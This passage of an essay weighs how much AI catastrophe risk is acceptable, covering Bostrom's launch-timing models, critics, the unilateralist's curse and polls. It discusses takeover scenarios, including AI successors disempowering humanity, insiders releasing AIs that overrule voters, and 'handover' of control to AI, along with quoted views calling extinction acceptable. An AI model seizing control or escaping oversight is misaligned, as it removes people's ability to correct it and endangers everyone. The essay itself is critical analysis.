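Bostrom also models the choice between launching AI now and waiting until it is safer. He assumes that people now alive die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year and that the risk from AI falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk. It costs the lives of 2.5 percent of people, each of whom would have had only an even chance of surviving a launch. Waiting is clearly better, and remains so for about nine years, until the risk is down to 19 percent. In general,

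best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once gives the longest life expectancy.

The table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 50 percent. Delays are in years, rounded to the nearest half-year. Each column keeps the previous column's assumptions and adds another.

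| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after AI | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29 | launch now | 4.5 |
| 5% | 9 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first column, delays are longest when progress is moderate. When progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the centuries people could gain. The prospect of a better life favours hurrying, while the declining value of extra years favours waiting.

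The starting risk matters as much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. At that level, someone who counts only years of life should launch immediately unless the risk is falling by more than about 37 percent a year.

Nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory concentrates on safety research first and reaches each later milestone at most a year late. This could reduce the risk of losing control of AI from 75 percent to 8 percent. The scenario is based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is not a reliable forecast. But if a year's work could achieve anything like that, there would be a strong case under Bostrom's model for accepting the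 delay.

The constant death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 2.5 percent, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come late in that period. If we put 0.8 percent into the first column's formula, with the risk again falling by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from nine and a half years to nearly 20. The right answer is somewhere between the two, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

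### A pause near the end

Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Safety researchers could then study that system directly instead of only weaker ones, test it under tight restrictions and use its abilities in their own research. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and much more slowly after that.

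Under the first column's formula, people facing a 20 percent risk should launch at once if the risk falls by 5 percent a year, but wait about two and a half years if it halves every year. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up the early stage so that the productive research can start sooner.

Bostrom also models safety testing. He assumes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails four times out of five. Suppose a developer thinks a system's risk is equally likely to be 80 percent or 5 percent. If the system passes one test, the probability that its risk is 80 percent falls from 50 to 17 percent. But if the two possibilities are 20 and 10 percent, a pass reduces the probability of the higher risk only from 50 to 47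 percent. A developer can therefore use such tests to identify a terrible system, but not to determine whether the remaining danger is tolerable. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

Bostrom's advice may require a company to pause before fully deploying advanced AI, but a company that has raced to build it before its competitors will have a strong incentive not to. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, but notes that any lead is currently only a few months.

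He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and assumes that one person could set the launch date. Real pauses could fail in many ways. Work might move into secret military programmes, a temporary halt might become a permanent ban, or computing power might accumulate during the pause, so that development resumed with a sudden and dangerous leap.

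### Who loses by waiting

The best launch date depends on the person. Suppose again that the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A sick woman who can expect to live five more years maximises her life expectancy with an immediate launch, and on Bostrom's assumptions she should welcome it at any risk below 65 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until she begins to age, and she benefits from every fall in the risk.

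Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because those who are worse off have less to lose and many of them cannot wait for better odds. A society that gives extra weight to benefits for its worst-off members, as prioritarianism recommends, should therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's benefits equally. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their relative youth does not necessarily favour waiting.

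Some of those who would lose most from a delay are also a minority, but they have very little power, which complicates the complaint about powerful minorities. Terminally ill people cannot decide when AI arrives, and most of the officials who could delay it are well enough to wait. Bostrom worries that if the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may find its own reasons to postpone it for decades.

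AI executives cannot claim to speak for the sick and poor on this basis. Most executives are neither sick nor poor, and Bostrom himself notes that some people may want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence. He also warns that people's stated wishes may differ from their narrow interests, because they may disagree about the danger or care about other people.

The argument also depends on the poor actually receiving the benefits, since the model assigns everyone the same 1,400 years. If a poor person had only a 10 percent chance of receiving the treatment after a successful launch, their threshold would fall from 97 to 77 percent, because they would run the same risk of extinction as everyone else for a much smaller expected benefit. With a 1 percent chance, it would fall to 25 percent.

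### A full cup

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age does not make a person much better off. On this view, a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 anyway has 40 years to lose and no valuable years to gain. She should accept no risk from AI if it would not improve the quality of her life, and at most a 50 percent risk if it would make every year twice as good. A 75-year-old has little to lose either way. Prioritarians who held this view would give most weight to the young, who have not yet had a full life, and would launch AI much later.

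Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the pain, loneliness and failing abilities that often accompany it today. People who were young and healthy again, with their friends and families still around them, would have as much reason to go on living as anyone else. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which over two thirds would give up no more than a month of their next year in exchange for perfect health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

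The study is good evidence against assuming that old people consider their lives complete. But the patients were valuing one more year of life rather than a thousand, and nobody asked whether they would risk a grandchild's life to get it. Bostrom's argument may persuade many people who hold the full cup view. Those who still hold it after hearing him have made no mistake about facts or probabilities. They disagree with him about values, and his model settles that disagreement in his favour by assuming that long lives are worth having.

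### Interests and preferences

Häggström objects that the model is based on a calculation of people's interests rather than on what they want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would be astonished by the question rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. A defender of the model could say that such people are confused and would agree with Bostrom if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he does reject using it to justify a 95 percent risk of killing everyone for the prospect of very long lives.

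Bostrom's guess about the average person is plausible, though he has no survey to support it. People can also give a poor answer to a question they have never considered. Bostrom informs the public much as a doctor tells a patient who refuses surgery what will happen without it. The patient may change her mind, but the doctor still needs her agreement.

When readers on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, he replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis can inform it. He added that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. But the analogy doesn't capture the problem of consent, because a patient who refuses surgery avoids its risks, while a person who objects to the risk from AI is still exposed to it if others go ahead.

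Häggström also complains that the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom answer objections to his reckless conclusions by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a better view. It is normal in philosophy to explore a theory without believing it. Still, Bostrom opens his abstract by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery, without qualification, and a hurried policymaker could easily miss that the argument counts only existing people.

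Even people who care only about those now alive may want more than long and pleasant lives. The LessWrong readers mentioned wishing that their children live happily, that the world not end, and that they live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI might help people understand the world better. On children, Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for the young is a reason for delay, but that it may roughly cancel out against concern for ageing parents, which is a reason for haste. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had left for later.

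His answer about families is not convincing. Most people would be sad to lose an 85-year-old parent, but would find the death of a five-year-old child far worse, even if the child could otherwise expect only an ordinary lifespan. And the wish for humanity to continue has no obvious counterpart that favours haste.

Even a modest wish of this kind can change the best launch date considerably. Suppose, as one reader suggested, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's simplest timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent and life expectancy is 774 years. People who would accept 696 years could wait almost 22 years, until the risk was 16 percent. That would halve the risk of extinction, and they could still expect to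 live more than 17 times as long as they would without AI.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defended the paper in the same discussion. He thinks most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and much less about descendants who may live centuries from now. He cites as evidence that birth rates are falling and that political debate is almost entirely about living people. If he is right, a calculation of living people's welfare comes close to reflecting what they want.

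Birth rates are poor evidence for this, since someone who wants no children may still be horrified by the thought of everyone else's children dying. But Barnett's wider point is a fair challenge to longtermists, whose theories can give 8 billion living people almost no weight compared with the trillions who might live in the future. He also admits that his case for developing AI quickly depends largely on the risk being low. His disagreement with Häggström, who puts the risk well into double digits, is therefore partly about how high the risk is.

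### Whether delay is also imposed

Barnett argues that a government that pauses AI harms the people who die for lack of the medicine AI would have brought. He compares such a government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. Another participant replied that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed the patients who needed it, whereas a factory that gives people cancer has harmed them. Barnett answered that the scientist declines to help, while the government blocks others from helping.

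He is right that a ban is not the same as doing nothing. But the gunman is so clearly in the wrong because the operation endangers only the patient, who wants it. If the surgeon's equipment had a 5 percent chance of blowing up the town, the police could stop the operation to protect the neighbours, even though the patient would die. They would owe her an explanation and every safer treatment available, but they would not wrong her in the way the surgeon would wrong the neighbours by operating without their agreement.

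Bostrom drew a similar distinction in reply to a different objection. A reader pointed out that in his simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing a random 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. But if it matters how a death comes about, it also matters that ageing kills the people who die during a pause, while a failed launch would kill people through something its developers chose to do. His defence of the model therefore weakens the claim that delay and launch impose risks of the same kind.

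Someone who rejects the distinction and simply counts lives may still favour caution. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. At 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people die from all causes in 47 days. Even if AI would have saved everyone who died during a one-year pause, the pause would need to lower the risk by only about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. If it lowered the risk by less, a person who counts only living people's lives should oppose it.

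Supporters of delay often add that extinction is irreversible, whereas humanity can always launch later. But for the woman with cancer, dying during a pause is as final as dying in a catastrophe. A pause may also be hard to undo. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of enormous investment, which a pause would break and which would be hard to restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

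Even if a delay is difficult to end, investors can return and voters can repeal a ban, whereas nobody can correct a mistaken launch that kills everyone. This difference matters even on a person-affecting view. At today's death rates, about nine in ten of the people now alive would still be alive after an unnecessary ten-year delay and could benefit from AI then, while none of them would survive a failed launch. The remaining tenth would have died during the delay, losing their chance to benefit so that others could be safer. They could reasonably demand that the delay last no longer than the safety work requires, but their claim to be saved does not give them a right to put everyone else's life at risk.

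## The view that a minority with better values may act against the majority

The woman with cancer appeals to her own interest in living, but others would take or refuse the risk on everyone's behalf because they think their values are better than the public's. They can point to minorities that were later judged to be right. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania, published a book in 1737 that condemned his fellow Quakers for keeping slaves, and they disowned him the following year. Two decades later Philadelphia's Quakers began to discipline members who traded in slaves, and today almost everyone agrees with Lay about slavery.

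Effective altruists used Lay's example against Cremer and Kemp, who object to letting one small group's moral theory determine which risks everyone takes. They replied that a few centuries ago most people held abhorrent views about other races, women and animals. If unpopularity were a good reason to distrust a moral view, they argued, then Lay, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet. One participant doubted that anyone in the discussion knew what people in Nigeria, Iran or China thought about race in 1780. Even so, a view's popularity is weak evidence of whether it is right.

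Opponents of this view conceded that being in a minority is not evidence of error, but asked how similar small groups had gone wrong in the past. People remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the many who were wrong. It also matters who gains from an opinion. Bentham argued for reducing privileges that he enjoyed himself, whereas an AI executive who concludes that the public should bear more risk may become very rich if the public does.

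Slavery is also a strange example of a majority's mistake. In South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860, slaves made up more than half of the population, and none of them could vote. Slavery probably would not have survived an election if they had been able to vote in it. The example therefore counts against excluding the people who bear the harm from the decision, and when a few company executives decide how much AI risk is acceptable, they exclude far more of those people than a national vote does.

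Wider voting cannot help everyone, though. Animals cannot vote, and many people argue that factory farming is a wrong on the scale of slavery. People who will be born in 2200 cannot vote either, nor can AI systems, which may or may not be able to feel anything. An electorate of living humans might put future generations at risk to get cheaper goods, or keep millions of sentient machines in misery because their work was useful. A minority that objected on behalf of those who cannot vote would have a much better case than one that merely had unusual tastes.

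### From being right to being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund separates three claims in the case for rule by the wise: that there are correct answers about what a society should do, that some people know these answers better than others, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Lay's story supports the first claim but gives less support to the second, since the slaveholders were also sure they were right. Estlund is willing to accept the first two claims but rejects the third.

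In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends giving more power to well-informed citizens by comparing voters to jurors. A defendant has a right not to be punished if the jurors ignored the evidence or convicted him because they disliked him. Voters also make decisions that affect other people's lives, liberty and property, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to competent decisions. Since many voters know very little about the policies they vote on, he is open to voting tests and to extra votes for people who know more. On this view, people who have never thought about how AI could go wrong should not help decide how much risk to everyone's lives is acceptable.

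Estlund replies that being right does not give anyone authority over others. He thinks such authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. An educated elite may also share unnoticed biases that could do more harm than its knowledge does good.

Brennan's comparison with juries counts more against AI companies than against voters, because a judge would dismiss a juror who stood to earn millions from a conviction, however well he understood the evidence. The comparison also gives a reason to take power away from incompetent people, but it doesn't show that the best-informed may seize it.

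Estlund's position looks weakest in extreme cases. If the public voted to torture sentient AIs for entertainment, an engineer who knew they could suffer would not have to help. But she could refuse, resign or publish what she knew, and none of these acts requires authority over anyone else. Lay also relied on persuasion. Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and led about 70 other people to freedom, broke the law and defied most voters, but she mainly risked her own life and those of people who chose to go with her. A company that built a dangerous AI against the public's wishes would be as confident as Tubman was, but it would endanger people who had not agreed to the risk.

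Those who cannot vote may still need somebody to act for them. Courts appoint guardians for children, and Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. A judge can remove a guardian, though, and the Welsh commissioner can advise public bodies but not overrule them. An AI executive who appoints himself trustee for trillions of future beings is accountable to nobody. He also has to decide which future beings he represents, because what is good for future humans may be bad for future machines.

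### The same premise, opposite policies

Longtermists usually favor caution for the sake of future generations, even if most living people would prefer AI's benefits sooner. In the earlier 20-fold example, giving the future a hundred times the weight of present lives lowered the acceptable risk from 14 percent to 0.16 percent.

Barnett argues that this reasoning does not work for AI if we are impartial. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would also destroy everything that future generations might have achieved. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity could build its own civilisation, and if its members had good lives, most of the value of the future would survive. He compares this to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive now will die and be replaced by others. He considers it speciesist to insist that the successors be human, and compares people who do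 so to nationalists who value the nation above the individuals in it.

Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. But those people could also gain longer and better lives from AI, so he thinks the main question is how much risk is worthwhile for them. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay by arguing that AI successors would not be conscious, or would suffer, but he complains that supporters of delay rarely make either argument in detail.

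We can add his argument to the earlier formula for the acceptable-risk threshold. Let s be the value of the AI civilisation that would replace us, as a share of the value of humanity's own future, F. Extinction then costs only part of that future:

threshold = [U(with AI) − U(without AI)] / [U(with AI) + (1 − s) × F]

For the person with γ at 2 who sets F at 600, the thresholds are as follows.

| Value of the AI civilisation compared with humanity's future | Threshold |
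|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.31% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 14% |
| 101% | 100% |

In the last row, the successors' future is only one hundredth better than ours, and this person would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Uncertainty about AI consciousness does not always lead to caution. An even chance that the successors' future is as valuable as ours, and otherwise worthless, gives an average value of 50 percent of ours and a threshold of 0.31 percent. But a one-in-ten chance that it is ten times as valuable, and otherwise worthless, gives an average of 100 percent and a threshold of 14 percent. Two people who agree on every moral principle can therefore favour opposite policies because they disagree about what future AIs would experience.

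Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a future left to AI successors to be worth very little. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they do care about other minds, including those that run on transistors. But they doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the way that matters, and think that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds have no interest in letting other kinds of mind exist. The first superintelligence might therefore use up the resources that human and alien civilisations depend on and leave a lifeless universe.

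They also deny that we must choose between humans and machines. Humanity could wait until it understood how to create minds that live well, and then build them without killing anyone. This weakens Barnett's argument even for people who think AIs can flourish. If the slower route also leads to many happy AIs, F already includes their happiness, so a hasty takeover would have to produce as much value as humans and AIs would have enjoyed together.

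Barnett thinks the AIs that companies build may have values no worse than ours, because human data will shape them. He may be right, but that is a reason to find out before accepting a risk of extinction.

Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the human species as such. He imagines one future in which everyone now alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In another, everyone now alive suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new population of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the misery in the second future is enough to explain the choice. A fairer test would give living people the same lives in both futures and vary only who came after them.

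### The dispute over utilitarians at AI companies

In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Suicidal Compassion* in AI Frontiers. The essay is about total utilitarians, for whom only the sum of well-being counts. AIs might get more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy and might also become far more numerous. A total utilitarian would then have a reason to give them nearly all resources, even if this left humans with almost nothing. Hendrycks warned that people at AI companies might act on conclusions like this.

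Critics of utilitarianism have long imagined a "utility monster", a being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that, by utilitarian reasoning, it ought to receive everything. Hendrycks fears that AI could make such a being real. Carl Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary", and have discussed a compromise that reserves a small share of resources for humans.

Hendrycks worries about what the people he names would do if they had to choose between securing human survival and preserving the possibility of vast AI happiness. He does not accuse anyone of planning extinction, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. But suppose the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in control of society. A utilitarian at an AI company might think this would permanently lock in bad decisions. She might then release AIs that shared her values and could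 take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

The evidence that utilitarians run AI companies is mostly indirect. Hendrycks points to marriages, a shared house and earlier careers that link leading figures, especially at Anthropic, to effective altruism. But someone can belong to that movement without being a total utilitarian, and a total utilitarian can respect the result of a vote.

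The most striking remarks he quotes come from people he calls accelerationists, who value intelligence and complexity more than well-being. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding it for success), said that if humans really were holding the universe back, their extinction "would be OK". According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he also said in July 2023 that "we should not resist succession". Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Page's views are known largely from reports of his arguments with Elon Musk, which are weaker evidence than Sutton's own statements.

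Musk seems to have moved towards Page's position. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he now sees humanity as a "biological bootloader" that will have succeeded if superintelligence reaches the stars. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.

Nobody knows how common such opinions are. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Critch thinks roughly another 10 percent are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior. These are his own estimates rather than survey results. The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to openparliament.ca.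 Teslo has heard people in San Francisco call human extinction acceptable if something better follows, but does not think the view is common. Employees also have a reason to hide such opinions, since one man announced shortly after posting them that he no longer worked at Musk's company xAI because of his posts.

Some effective altruists objected that Hendrycks had misrepresented a movement that worries about human extinction almost obsessively. They pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs may feel nothing or may suffer, and an AI with the wrong goals would not try to make anyone happy. They also criticised him for treating the unpleasant conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, since a slave owner could have rejected impartiality in the same way. This is fair, but revulsion at a theory's conclusions can still be evidence against the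 theory. The slave owner's revulsion deserved little weight because he profited from slavery, and most people who object to human extinction have no comparable interest in deceiving themselves.

Hendrycks recommends an alternative he calls Eigenism, which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, had already attacked the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. In the full version of Eigenism, the connection between two beings depends on how similar their information is, and each additional copy of the same mind counts for less. Adelstein objects that he would then have to care more about a stranger who shared his favourite colour than about an otherwise identical stranger who did not. He says the theory also implies that a parent should rescue someone else's child from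 a fire instead of her own if the other child were more like her. He also objects that if many copies of a person were already suffering, creating more copies to suffer would hardly matter under the theory.

Adelstein also calculates that, on Hendrycks's illustrative figures, each of us should count our own interests about 360 billion times as heavily as a foreign stranger's. An AI executive would then give 8 billion foreign strangers together about one forty-fifth of the weight he gives himself. He would still fear for his own life and his family's, but the danger to the rest of the world would barely affect his decision. Hendrycks does not present the figures as definitive, and better ones might avoid this result. But a theory meant to protect humanity from reckless developers should not come so close to excusing a selfish one. People who love their own children most can believe, without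 relying on Eigenism, that strangers' lives also matter a great deal.

Hendrycks also suggests that the US government should eventually block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. But screening people for their moral beliefs would keep out future reformers like the abolitionist Benjamin Lay along with dangerous fanatics. A law could instead forbid everyone, whatever their philosophy, from doing what Hendrycks fears most, which is releasing an AI that could overrule the voters.

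### Handing control to a wiser machine

By late 2026, much of the argument was about a future in which humans survive but no longer rule. People in the industry use the word "handover" for humanity letting an AI decide its future. An employee of a leading laboratory told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Others favour it. Adelstein, as Hendrycks quotes him, thinks AIs that reflect on philosophy would be "likelier to get the right answers to important moral questions". The essayist Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they intended.

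Supporters of a handover want a machine to rule because it would be the wisest ruler, so Estlund's objection still applies. An AI that knew every correct answer would still need the right to impose its answers on people. Voters might be able to grant that right, much as they let an independent central bank set interest rates. But a legislature can change a central bank's powers, whereas people might be unable to take power back from a superintelligence. If only a company's employees checked whether the AI was aligned, the public would have to trust the employees' values as well as the machine's.

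In November 2026 Axios reported that leading AI executives were criticising the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei rejected the charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds his answer consistent with his earlier public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest that he does support a handover.

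Mowshowitz believes that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is to avoid building superintelligent AI. If he is right, Amodei's private opinion matters less than it seems. A company that never favoured handing over control could still do so because it had built the system and had no other plan.

### The unilateralist's curse

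Even if every developer is sincere and cares only about the common good, it can be dangerous to let each of them act alone. Suppose five companies have the same values and would launch a new AI only if they put the risk of catastrophe below 5 percent. The true risk is 10 percent, and their estimates are 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 percent, which average out to the true figure. Four companies hold back, but the most optimistic one launches and exposes everyone to a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

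Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N people independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person independently has a 16 percent chance of launching by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 29 percent for two people, 58 percent for five and 97 percent for twenty. Adding well-meaning people who can act alone therefore makes a harmful launch more likely, even if they are all equally careful.

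One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Their example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is closer to the situation in AI. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI company that races because it distrusts its rivals could make the same mistake.

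Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. If they cannot, each of them should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly, since one person's decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the project's value to be above zero. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero.

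The curse also affects decisions that any one person can block, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Requiring every person on Earth to agree before anyone built superintelligence would create the same problem on a much larger scale. The curse is therefore a reason to prefer decisions that draw on many people's judgement over decisions that one person can force or prevent, not a reason for caution in general.

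In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020), David Hornbein argues that people who defied their societies have often done great good. His examples include Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle throughout history might not have done more good than harm. Hornbein thinks general pressure to conform would slow progress, and that people who want to prevent a particular action should explain what harm it would do.

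That is good advice for most of science and politics. But if Semmelweis had been wrong, his colleagues would have wasted some time and could have gone back to their old habits, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. A reader of Hornbein's post suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would let dissenters develop unpopular ideas without testing them on everyone.

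Another reader noted that the curse depends on everyone wanting the same thing. Suppose the five companies all correctly estimate the risk at 10 percent, but the highest risks they would accept are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 33 percent. The last company launches even though it has judged the danger correctly. A minority with unusual values may therefore seem exempt from the curse.

A minority that believes its values are better than other people's must think that moral views can be mistaken, and its own could be mistaken too. If many groups are free to act on their own moral judgement, the first to launch a risky AI system will probably be the one whose moral errors most favour launching. The minority could avoid this problem by saying that its values are merely different, but then it could not claim to know better than the people it overruled.

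## Do the public and AI developers differ in values or in beliefs?

Outsiders may be unable to tell a company that would accept a 33 percent risk of catastrophe from one that would accept only 2 percent but estimates the risk at 1 percent, because both go ahead. A company whose executives share the public's values and fears might also go ahead because they expect great wealth and influence if the project succeeds.

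The remedy depends on why the public and AI developers disagree about acceptable risk. Evidence can narrow the gap if they hold different beliefs, but a difference in values calls for a fair procedure for making the decision. If developers accept more risk because they have more to gain, the remedy is to change what they gain or lose by going ahead.

Mistaking the cause of the disagreement could waste a great deal of effort. Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, but if incentives are the cause, their replacements would face the same rewards and rivals. Publishing more safety tests will not end the dispute if it stems from different values.

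### What the polls measure

The best recent figures on American opinion come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly and 27 percent at about the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

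About eight in ten also considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half felt the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

These answers show what people want from policy but not why they want it. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and would accept 5 percent will say AI is developing too fast, and so will someone who puts it at 2 percent and would accept 1 percent. Others may not be thinking of catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The importance ratings come closer to measuring values, but respondents didn't have to give up any innovation to get more control.

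CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. At least some of those who worry must therefore accept some danger, although the poll did not show how much.

Campaign groups have also commissioned polls, and their wording needs closer reading. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The pause result may differ so much from CBS's because a conditional pause sounds milder than a stop. Gold reports that half of registered voters in the September 2026 poll for Alex Bores's organisation thought AI was moving too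 fast. That is a smaller share than AP-NORC found among all adults, so the sponsor's interest does not seem to have inflated this figure.

Some attitudes towards AI have changed too quickly to reflect settled values. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans. Donald Trump became president in between, and people may have been judging who would control AI more than the technology itself. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults.

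Public support for regulation has been steadier. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In a March 2026 poll, 74 percent of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Attitudes to AI differ between countries, so American opinion cannot represent the world's. For a paper published in 2021, Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), respondents in the richer countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while those in developing countries were more enthusiastic. This fits Jones's conclusion that poorer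 people would accept more risk for higher living standards. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and people can be enthusiastic about AI in general without being willing to risk extinction for it.

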